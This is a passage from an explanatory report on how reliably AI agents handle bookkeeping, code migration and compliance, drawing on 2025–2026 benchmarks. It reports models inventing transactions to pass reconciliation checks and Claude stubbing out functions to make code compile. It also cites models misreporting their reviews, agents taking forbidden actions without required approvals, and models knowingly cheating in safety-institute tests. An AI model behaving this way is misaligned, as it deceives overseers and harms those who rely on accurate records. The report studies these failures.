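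Debiting the equipment account leaves every total in agreement but makes the month's profit almost $600 too high, because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a case like this in a simulated law firm. An agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the costs that the firm had advanced on behalf of clients. The detailed ledger and the general ledger both showed a balance of zero, so the agent reported that the accounts needed no adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense instead of as client advances, so both balances left them out. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document that determined how to treat them. If the client repaid the money the following year, the firm's profit would be $23,500 too low in the first year and too high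 by the same amount in the second.

### A year of one company's books

In July 2025 Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, in which models closed a real software company's books month by month for a year. The company had millions of dollars in revenue, and a certified public accountant provided the correct balances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes the results. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, but in later months balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Twelve errors of 1%, all in the same direction, would add up to only about 12%, so the first month's accuracy overstated the models' reliability over the year.

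The models miscategorized some transactions. They also recorded some before understanding the source data, then had trouble undoing those entries. Once the books contained mistakes, the models stopped trying to correct them and made more.

The models had to pass reconciliation checks as they worked, and they did. When the numbers didn't agree, models invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make up the difference, according to passages from Penrose's write-up quoted in a reader discussion on frontpage. Penrose had told them "in no uncertain terms" not to do this. Human bookkeepers sometimes do something similar, called a plug entry.

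Suppose the books show $10,400 in cash and the bank statement shows $10,000, because nobody recorded a $400 payment to a supplier. If a model invents a $400 bank charge, the cash account matches the statement and the books still balance. But the books now contain a false expense and still show $400 owing to the supplier, so somebody may pay the bill again next month. If the model instead stops and reports the $400 difference, the close is unfinished, but a person could find the missing payment in a few minutes.

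Much stronger models have replaced the ones AccountingBench tested, so its results are now historical. Most later benchmarks cover separate tasks or a single close, and it isn't known how far the models of late 2026 would drift over the same year of books.

### Correct entries and wrong balance sheets

Conversely, a model can add up correct entries wrongly. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from made-up businesses. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet. The researchers scored each model's reported balance sheet and also used an ordinary program to compute the balance sheet its entries implied.

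DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet 47.3% of the time, but the balance sheet the model produced was correct only 6.7% of the time. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. An office can close this gap by having accounting software add up the entries. No model produced a correct balance sheet more than 46% of the time, though the models tested included several small or older ones and none of the strongest from late 2026.

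Citation errors are harder to fix with software. In a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citing lowered that figure by only 1.4 points. An auditor who followed one of these citations would find the wrong invoice, or one that didn't fully support the entry.

Tumpati and colleagues also tested a program that showed a model which sections of its balance sheet didn't match its own entries, and by how much. The model could then revise its answer once. In the three model families tested, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points. But smaller models scored 13 to 52 points lower on another part of the test, in which the documents contradicted each other and the correct response was to report the contradiction without producing a balance sheet. Feedback about whether numbers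 match may lead a model to make them match when it shouldn't, much as the reconciliation checks did in AccountingBench.

### Scores on separate tasks

DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tests models on 101 questions in eight areas, including classifying transactions, writing journal entries, reconciling bank accounts and closing the month. The best score has risen quickly. It was about 66% in the first round of 2026, which the company published as *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*. GPT-5.4 came first in the March round, *AI Accounting Benchmark* (2026), with 77.3%, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. Claude Opus 4.7 later led the table with 79.2%. By August, Grok 4.5 led 42 models with 84.2%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*.

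The test has only 101 questions, so the gap between the last two leaders amounts to about five answers. Scores for individual areas are even less precise, since a single question on the month-end close is worth more than eight points. But the gap between areas was large. In April, ERP News reported accuracy above 90% on classification and journal entries, and a sharp drop on the month-end close. DualEntry has a commercial interest in showing that models need accounting software around them. However, its results fit the other evidence, because a close combines many of the simpler tasks and also requires someone to notice what is missing.

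Classifying transactions is the most repetitive of these jobs. Digits, another accounting software company, had general-purpose models and outsourced accountants classify the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses. A panel of professional accountants supplied the correct answers. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that the best models beat the outsourced accountants. Digits' own system scored 97.8%, and Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* puts the best general-purpose model 17 points lower when it had one attempt. That is about 380 wrong transactions, compared with 44 for Digits' system, and the books could still balance with all 380 errors in them.

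In an earlier Digits test on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses, no general-purpose model reached 70%. Public Accountant says it helps to tell the model which account paid, because an Uber ride on a company credit card may belong in a different category from one that is part of the cost of serving a customer. It also helps to prevent the model from choosing categories the client doesn't use. Both changes work by giving the model information that a bookkeeper at the company would already have. Without that information, the classification procedure isn't fully specified, and some of the errors are guesses about the company's rules.

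The same weakness appears in more specialised work. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tested 12 models on accounting for digital currencies. They averaged 72% to 77% with partial credit, but the best model fully solved only 56.8% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each. Models routinely got the amount and one side of the entry right but chose the wrong account for the most important line, an error that a balancing check would not catch.

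### Spreadsheets and the month-end close

Finance departments keep much of their work in spreadsheets, which are often untidy. *Finch*, a benchmark presented at a 2026 computational linguistics conference, uses files and emails from the failed energy company Enron and from financial institutions. Experts spent more than 700 hours turning them into 172 workflows, which involve 1,710 spreadsheets with 27 million cells. A workflow may combine several jobs, such as importing data, calculating and writing a report. The strongest model tested, GPT 5.1 Pro, passed 38.4% of the workflows, taking an average of 16.8 minutes on each. That model dates from late 2025, and some of the workflows require financial knowledge as well as careful execution.

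The *APEX-Accounting* benchmark, which includes the law firm example, is closer to ordinary bookkeeping. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written training data to AI developers, built it with the finance software company Ramp. For the July 2026 version, experienced accountants wrote 160 tasks set in ten simulated companies at month-end. An agent received a short request with no list of files or explanation of the method. It had to find the evidence among spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting records, and a model graded its answer against about 14 criteria.

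| Measure | Best result in July 2026 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, on average | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Tasks fully correct at least once in eight runs | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Tasks fully correct in all eight runs | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any run. Benchek and colleagues had picked tasks on which three earlier models did badly, so models should do better on an ordinary month-end close.

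The researchers examined 74 failures by the three best models, none of which involved the use of a tool. The agents usually found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong rule. Claude Fable 5 released a restricted $15,000 donation because it treated a program director's report as the donor's written permission. In a hotel's accounts, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a fixed number of room-nights by leaving out rooms that were out of order. In seven cases, a model worked out a correct figure and then dropped or contradicted it. Those seven are clearly failures of execution, whereas the donation required judgement about what counts as permission.

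This may be why a better harness hardly helped. Ramp's harness blocked repeated tool calls, checked each call before running it and let the agent delegate parts of the work to other agents, but software of this kind can't determine whether a donor gave permission. The harness raised the average score by only 1.2 points, and most of that gain came from one model.

By November the leading score had reached 71.5%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon first, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 within about a point. The benchmark had shrunk to 100 tasks by then, so the rise from July may not be due only to better models. On a typical task with about 15 criteria, a score of 71.5% leaves about four unmet. The best models still fully completed only a small share of tasks on the first try, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

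### Models compared with accountants

Low scores mean little unless we know how people would do. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a Mercor study from October, Barton (2026) had 12 licensed CPAs with an average of about five and a half years' experience complete four simplified tasks from the benchmark. For each task, they had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table.

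The accountants averaged about 37%, with individual scores ranging from zero to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. It cost $0.21 for each criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

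The tasks were hard for people partly because Mercor had originally designed them to defeat models. They contained easily missed details that affected one another, so one overlooked number could ruin most of the table. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and didn't already know the company. Barton therefore doesn't conclude that models can replace accountants, and notes that the study tested what models do best, which is searching files and following detailed instructions closely.

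Rote work requires those same skills, so the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to delegate a well-defined task. But it covers only four tasks, and a model that got each attempt right 90% of the time would still have a 12% chance of 20 perfect attempts in a row. Claude Opus 5 can be perfect when the instructions are clear and the task is of moderate length, but on the full benchmark, where agents have to work out for themselves what a close requires, even the best miss more than a quarter of the criteria.

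### Tax returns

Calculating a tax return seems like an ideal rote procedure because the boxes are fixed and the rules are published. TaxCalcBench, from the tax software company Column Tax, gives models a person's details in structured form and has them calculate a US federal income tax return. The best model got roughly a third of the returns exactly right. An Accounting Today article responding to such benchmarks points out that the models had to do the whole calculation without tax software.

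When a model uses a tax program, its job is to enter the right figures in the right boxes, and a correct total can again hide mistakes. In a UK value-added tax (VAT) return, a business reports the tax it charged on sales and the tax it can reclaim on purchases, then pays the difference. If a supplier refunds £20 of VAT, the business should subtract £20 from the amount it reclaims. If the model instead adds £20 to the tax on sales, the payment will be correct, but both reported figures will be £20 too high. Comparing only the payment with last quarter's would not reveal the error.

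### From one good month to a clean year

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of closing any given month without an error. If its errors were independent from month to month, it would have a 28% chance of getting through a year without an error. To have a 90% chance of an error-free year, it would need to close about 99.1% of months without an error.

Errors would probably cluster in bookkeeping too. An agent that misclassifies a software subscription in January may repeat the mistake every month, especially if it looks at January's books to see how the company treats such payments.

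In *APEX-Accounting*, experts specified each company's balances from earlier periods, so an agent never had to work from its own previous close. In a real year, the agent would start February from the balances it produced in January, including any errors. A benchmark that resets the books after each task can't measure how those errors carry forward.

There is better evidence for using AI alongside an accountant. In a field study by researchers at Stanford and MIT, accountants who used AI bookkeeping software finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner on average, with ledgers that were 12% more detailed and no loss of quality, according to Public Accountant. MIT Sloan reports that they also moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as quality assurance and talking to clients. In that arrangement, an accountant who knows the business can correct one month's mistakes before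 the next month begins.

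## Code migration: evidence from large rewrites

In a code migration, programmers move a program to a new language, library or version and try to keep its behavior the same. Once they have decided what will replace each old construct, much of the work is rote substitution across thousands of files. Companies used to put off such projects because they took so long. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several companies that took them on in 2026, including Shopify, X and Discord.

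Migration suits agents unusually well because the old program still runs. A programmer can compare the old and new versions on any input, whereas a bookkeeper has outside records for only some accounts.

### How software checks a migration

The first check is the compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run. It examines every line and reports where each error is. It rejects code that breaks the language's rules, such as code that passes text to a function that needs a number. In some languages, a separate type checker catches these errors. The compiler for Rust, the language the code was moved to in the largest cases below, also rejects many memory mistakes, such as using memory that the program has already released.

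Code can compile and still do the wrong thing, so programmers also write tests, which run part of a program and compare its output with the expected result. Tests written before the migration are especially valuable because their expected results did not come from the model.

Programmers can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a developer who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to move part of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The developer required the outputs to match byte for byte. The port came to about 25,000 lines, took two weeks and caused no known regressions (failures in things that used to work). But the developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, so they worked with little independence.

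*Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that automates more of the checking. It runs the old and new code on identical inputs, allows decimal results to differ within a stated tolerance, and generates extra edge cases. It also plants defects in the new code to see whether the tests catch them, because passing tests that miss known defects is weak evidence that the code is correct.

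### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator wrote it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun's 535,496 lines of code to Rust in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that makes the model.

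Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours, which produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. A second document set out how long the program needed each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, he had Claude translate all 1,448. One copy of the model wrote each translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once.

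The process went wrong several times. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began interfering with each other's unsaved changes. Later, when Sumner asked for all the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled without the errors being fixed. Sumner changed the instructions, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours.

| Stage | Errors found |
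|---|---|
| Compiling the first draft | About 16,000 compiler errors |
| First full test run on the build servers | 972 test files with failures |
| Two days later | 23 test files with failures |
| Merging into the main code on May 14 | No failures on six platforms |
| After merging, up to July 8 | 19 known regressions |

The compiler reported about one error for every 33 lines of the original. One mistake can cause several errors, and Sumner was also splitting the program into about 100 parts, so this rate doesn't measure the accuracy of individual steps. There is about one known regression for every 28,000 lines, and there may be others nobody has noticed. But the first draft didn't work, so the result is mostly due to repeated checking and repair.

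The tests were unusually thorough, making nearly 1.4 million comparisons on Linux. They were written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version without being migrated themselves. Sumner didn't delete or skip any of them, and he confirmed by hand that they were running. He read a lot of the Rust code beside the original, but the change added about a million lines, so he spent much of his effort checking that the copies of Claude reviewing the code were catching discrepancies. When something went wrong, he usually corrected the instructions that had produced the code and left the code itself to Claude.

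The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 17, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy on his computer. According to Sumner, hardly any users noticed the change, and the team has fixed all 19 regressions.

### GitHub: one component at a time

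*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the runtime, the harness behind GitHub's coding agent, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

Sumner had replaced everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. Toub's team accepted the need for temporary code and rewrote gradually. Engineer's Codex reports that the team moved one component per pull request (a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code). They shipped 135 releases along the way, so a fault was more likely to show up soon after the change that caused it, when the team had only one new component to suspect.

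Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, counts 128 pull requests and says the existing end-to-end tests, which run the whole program as a user would, checked the replacement code throughout. Toub gave each agent session its own copy of the files so that the sessions couldn't interfere with each other, as Sumner's first ones had. Fifteen agent sessions worked in parallel on one component, the session manager.

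Toub says the project took about $120,000 in model usage and three weeks of his own time, and thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub promoted it as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers that true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. Jovanović also says that no human read all 800,000 lines.

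By late August, Copilot's command-line tool was running on the new code, although GitHub kept the tool's terminal interface in TypeScript (GitHub, 2026). Neither Engineer's Codex nor Downie reports how many faults were found afterwards, so it is hard to tell whether the gradual method led to fewer regressions than Sumner's.

In a third case, people read even less of the code. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026), from Microsoft, describes moving a live service from Python to Rust. On one day in October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into its code. Eight hours of nothing but review would have given them about three and a half minutes for each. In practice, automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change, and people concentrated on the riskier changes and on those where the checks or reviewers disagreed. An error that every reviewer misses causes no disagreement,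 so a person may never look at it.

### Passing every test and still behaving differently

Most of Bun's regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line of the original added a file to a list and checked that it was in the right position. Zig always ran the whole line, but the Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from the build that users receive. The program still added the file in the debugging build but not in the users' build, so pages sometimes failed to update while a developer was editing them.

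Another regression began as a placeholder. Claude wrote 64 where the original used 2,048, and left a comment that the real value would come in a later phase. It never did, so the number of long file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A test would have exposed the problem only if it had used more than 270,272 such names.

Rounding can cause the same kind of trouble. Suppose a company splits each bill equally between two departments and rounds the first department's share to the nearest cent. Its program does this with Python's `round` function, and an agent translating the program to Rust uses Rust's function of the same name. When a number lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers, Python's function rounds to the even one, while Rust's rounds to the one further from zero.

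| Bill in cents | Exact half | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 503 | 251.5 | 252 | 252 |
| 504 | 252 | 252 | 252 |
| 501 | 250.5 | 250 | 251 |

A test suite containing the first three bills would pass, even though one of them involves half a cent. Adding the fourth bill would expose the difference between the versions. If the last digits of real bills are random, the versions will disagree on a quarter of the bills, and the first department would pay $25 too much over 10,000 bills.

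Running both versions on a few dozen real bills would almost certainly reveal this error, but rarer differences take many more inputs to find. If two versions disagree on one input in 10,000, comparing them on 10,000 random inputs gives a 63% chance of finding the difference, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000.

Some differences between Python and Rust never appear in ordinary data. Python integers can grow as large as memory allows. If the agent stores the company's running total in a common 32-bit Rust type, the total can't exceed 2,147,483,647 cents, or about $21.5 million. Adding one more cent would stop a debug build with an error, but in a normal release build the total would become about minus $21.5 million without warning. Years of bills from a small company might never reach that limit.

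The Bun team now uses fuzzing, which means feeding automatically generated inputs to a program, to test the parts of Bun that read code and data files. By July it had run those parts 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Sumner doesn't say how many of the faults behind those fixes came from the migration and how many were already in the Zig version. A faithful port copies old bugs too, and one of the regressions involved an old miscount in the Zig code that became reachable under the new limit on file names.

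### How many changes engineers accept

A finished rewrite doesn't show how many of the agents' changes were unusable. Microsoft's .NET team has better evidence from a ten-month trial of GitHub's coding agent on the core code of the .NET software platform. The team merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests, or 61%. A summary on daily.dev gives a success rate of 67.9%, perhaps because it leaves out requests that were still open.

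These tasks included general programming as well as migrations. The success rate was 84.7% for cleaning up and removing code, which is often close to rote work, and 54.5% for making code faster, which takes more judgement. Proper setup instructions raised the overall rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so some of the early failures probably had little to do with the model's ability to write code.

Acceptance is only a rough measure of accuracy. A team may reject a correct change that it no longer wants, or accept one with a fault that nobody has noticed. Even at the rate for cleanup, about one request in seven failed, which would be far too many without review.

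Nearly two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests. According to the daily.dev summary, such tests may encode incorrect behavior. If an agent misunderstands how a function should round, it can write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong answer. The existing tests at Bun and GitHub were written before the port, so they could not contain errors from a misunderstanding that arose during it.

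### Which migrations people write about

The Bun and GitHub reports describe successes that the companies' own engineers chose to write about. Sumner planned to spend a week on an experiment he didn't expect to work, and if he had given up after that week, he might not have written an article. Both projects also had a large set of existing tests and a supervisor with deep knowledge of programming, and both companies belong to groups that sell AI coding tools. The results are still real, but they can't show how often an ordinary company would succeed.

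*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a blog post by Arie van Deursen, criticises a Microsoft job advertisement with the goal "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." Van Deursen admires the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Sumner's port was faster than the advertised pace, so speed alone is no longer a good objection. The same method is much less certain to work on an old system that has few tests and whose original programmers have left.

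Engineer's Codex is enthusiastic about rewrites but concedes that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behavior. Suppose a company migrates a 30-year-old payroll program and runs the old and new versions side by side from March to May. The two versions could produce identical payslips throughout and still calculate different annual bonuses in December, when the bonus code runs for the first time since the migration.

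## Compliance work: evidence on keeping rules and approvals

Compliance work means following the rules that apply to an organisation and keeping records to prove it. Much of it is routine. An employee applies a written rule to every case, records the reason for each decision, gets an approval where the rule requires one, and files the result on time. For example, a bank has to check every new customer against a list of people under sanctions.

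Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of work. Suppose the bank has 10,000 new customers and five of them are on the list. An agent that cleared everyone without looking would be right 99.95% of the time, but it would miss all five customers the rule is meant to catch.

Omissions are also hard to find afterwards. A file may show a customer as cleared whether the agent checked the name and found no match or skipped the check. A missing payment can be found by comparing the ledger with the bank statement, but there is no comparable way to find a skipped check unless a separate program logs each check.

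### Right results without the required steps

When a customer phones a US bank to report an unauthorised payment, the bank may require written confirmation. If it does, Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments, requires the bank to tell the customer during the call and give an address. An agent that files the dispute without giving this notice produces the same dispute record as one that gives it. The bank remains responsible for the notice even if it delegates the call to an agent.

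*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks with requirements like this one, across six regulated fields including banking, insurance and healthcare. A program checked whether the final record was right. Other code and a model acting as judge then checked the conversation and the agent's actions against requirements drawn from regulations and the benchmark's own procedures.

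The agents reached the right result in 69% of the 840 runs, but did so while following every required step in only 14%. In banking, 132 of 140 runs (94%) ended with the right dispute record, but only eight of those met all the requirements. A bank that checked only the records would have counted all 132 as successes.

The standard was strict, since a run failed if it missed any requirement, however minor. But the judge doesn't seem to have been too harsh. On 120 runs that a software engineer also reviewed, the judge's reported accuracy figures imply that it passed 33 and the engineer passed 27. The researchers had used those runs to refine the judge's instructions, so the judge and the engineer might agree less on new runs. The best model tested, GLM-5.1, passed both checks in 21.7% of runs, but the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

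Of the 466 runs that reached the right result through a faulty process, 137 broke a rule that ordinary code could check, such as the order of two steps. Only the model judge flagged the other 329, mostly for what the agent had or hadn't told the customer.

In the main test, the harness filed a request only after the customer had confirmed its details. Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 when it could file requests itself, and the share of fully compliant runs fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Nearly all of that drop came from checks on the filing step. Without those checks, the share was 18.3%, and the difference from 20.8% could be due to chance. Having the harness control filing made the agent get the customer's confirmation, but it did little to help the agent meet the other requirements.

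### How a requirement weakens between agents

Companies often split a procedure among several agents. One reviews a request, another writes a plan, and a third acts on it. The third agent may see only the plan, so the plan has to preserve any requirement that the first agent found. Sun, Wang and colleagues measured how often it does in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (August 2026).

In one example, an agent has to send a summary to an outside vendor before a deadline. The reviewer notes that a security approval is missing and that nobody may send the summary without it. The handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The last agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

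The main experiment had 1,296 runs on six model configurations. In every run, the reviewer had correctly identified the missing requirement. The researchers varied only how the handoff passed it on, then recorded whether the requirement still worked as a condition for acting and whether the last agent chose a forbidden action:

| Kind of handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
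|---|---|---|
| Passes on the reviewer's finding in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortens it over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fits the requirement into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cites a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Shortens it but keeps the original fields | 27.8% | 0% |

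Shortening damaged more handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to the largest number of forbidden actions. A handoff that doesn't mention the approval may still recommend a safe action, while one that vaguely tells the next agent to check can make the approval look optional.

The researchers designed most of these handoffs to make the requirement harder to preserve, so the table doesn't show how often ordinary handoffs fail. A smaller comparison gives a better indication. A light summary weakened the requirement in a quarter of 48 runs and led to no forbidden actions. A normal two-stage handoff weakened it in all 48 runs, and the last agent then chose a forbidden action in 26 of them.

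The last agent couldn't see the full policy, and it was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone. An agent that could look up the policy might do better. The models also differed greatly. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in 216 runs, while DeepSeek V4-Pro chose one in 58% of its runs with thinking on and 43% with it off.

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and ran each through two versions of the last agent. Without the repair, 85.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. The repair added four facts from the original record: that work must stop, what condition remains unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. With the full repair, no runs ended in a forbidden action, but this was an easy test because the repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with a permitted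 one.

Another comparison suggests that the instruction to stop matters most. Adding only that instruction reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition reduced them to 73.4%. An agent can read that an approval is missing and still act without it.

Telling the last agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%. But the handoff was still wrong, so another agent that used it without the extra instruction could still make the mistake. It would be safer for a program to carry the four facts from agent to agent unchanged, outside the text that models rewrite. The same precaution may help a single agent whose software summarises its earlier work, though the study didn't test that.

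### Checking financial filings

US companies file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that software can read it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinAuditing*, used 1,102 problems from real filings to test whether 13 models could find mistakes in them:

| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Find figures with the wrong label | 12.4% | DeepSeek-V3 |
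| Say which of three kinds of error links two items | 91.8% | GPT-4o |
| Give the reported figure and what it should have been | 13.9% | Fin-o1-14B |

The first score is generous because it counts a problem as solved if any of the model's first 20 answers was right. In the third task, calculation errors made up 70% to 83% of most models' failures, and failing to find the reported figure typically made up another 10% to 27%. Fin-o1-14B made few calculation errors but often gave its answer in an invalid format.

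The scores are weak evidence about current models because the tested models are old, and the instructions forbade explanations and limited output to 512 tokens. A model had to calculate a sum from a filing of about 34,000 tokens with almost no room for written reasoning. The correct answers came from an industry committee's automated rules, so a company can already find these errors with ordinary software.

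*FinVerBench* (Silu Panda, 2026) is a newer test of whether a model can tell a faulty set of accounts from a sound one. Panda took the accounts of 43 large US companies and made copies with one wrong figure each. The main sample had 43 sound sets and 62 altered ones. Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the sound sets as wrong, and seven of those, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every set they were given. Flagging every set catches every error but doesn't help a reviewer tell which sets are faulty.

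The false alarms seldom came from bad arithmetic. In Cisco's accounts, for instance, GPT-4.1 correctly added three current assets to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the stated total of $35.0 billion as an error. The shortened accounts had left out the assets that made up the difference. The prompt probably encouraged this mistake, because its checklist included sums that hold only when every item is present. All the models received the same checklist, and different wording might have changed the results considerably.

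A conventional program that checked 15 relationships raised no false alarms but missed about half the errors. When Silu Panda extended it to 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every error-free set. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, classifying all 105 sets correctly. However, some of the altered figures had stray decimals that made them easier to detect. After rounding, the model caught 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model in the same family, flagged every set. An office that upgrades its model should therefore retest its checks.

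A reviewer also has to decide which errors matter. Accountants often use 5% as a first rule of thumb, but in 1999 guidance, SEC staff warned against relying on any numerical threshold alone, because a small misstatement can still be important. An agent that ignored everything below 5% would not follow that guidance.

A checker's verdict can depend on the information it is given. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models look for market manipulation in simulated trading. Removing names that revealed each trader's role lowered the models' detection scores by 8 to 18 points. In a related test, Claude Fable accepted more rule-breaking orders when it also saw the trader's reasons for them, and having it check the rules explicitly reduced the error. Sumner guarded against a similar problem at Bun by hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewing models. Most models also struggle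 to identify where in a conversation an agent broke a guideline and which guideline it was, according to *CompliBench* (2026).

### Slips, false reports and knowing breaches

An agent can leave out a required notice because it lost track of the rule. It can also leave out the notice but record that it was given, or write that the rule applies and then break it. The customer doesn't get the notice in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. A reminder may help an agent that would otherwise lose track of the rule, but it won't necessarily stop one that has already stated the rule correctly from breaking it.

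The study of Claude models overstating their reviews showed that inaccurate reports are common enough to matter. A false statement alone doesn't prove that the model knew it was false. Written reasoning that mentions a rule just before the agent breaks it is better evidence of awareness.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that models cheated in tests of hacking ability. It counts an action as cheating if it is outside the permitted scope or explicitly prohibited by the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions. When asked afterwards, models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model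 the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A firm therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it followed the rules.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures cheating on more ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds figures from two news reports, Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

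| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model matters a great deal, but a firm can't predict from even the lowest rate how often an agent would cheat in its own work. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. If the firm's procedure resembled that scenario, its agent might cheat in one run out of five.

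### Why the compounding formulas don't apply

The formula pⁿ assigns the same risk to every step. Whether an agent knowingly breaks a rule depends more on the situation, such as a missing approval close to a deadline, than on the number of steps. An agent might process thousands of complete files without any reason to break a rule, then break one in a five-step job because a document is missing.

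Suppose a rule requires two identity documents from each of 10,000 customers, and 300 files lack the second. An agent that makes one random error per thousand files will make about ten, on average fewer than one of them in an incomplete file. Another agent handles complete files perfectly but writes "verified" whenever the second document is missing. It is 97% accurate overall, but its 300 errors are all in the files that needed attention. A pilot on 100 complete files would find none of these errors.

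The formulas for checking and voting fail for similar reasons. A check that catches 90% of random slips may catch none of these false entries if it only confirms that each record is filled in. Voting won't help if every copy of the model makes the same false entry. A count of the finished records would show 10,000 customers marked as verified, and someone would have to look for each customer's documents to find the 300 who weren't verified.

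## How much checking delegated work needs

A person spending two minutes on each file would need more than 330 hours to search all 10,000 customer files for the 300 that lack a second document. A program that counts the documents in each file could list those 300 files in seconds. How much checking a job needs depends on the model's error rate and on details such as whether a program can do the checking.

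### Four questions about a task

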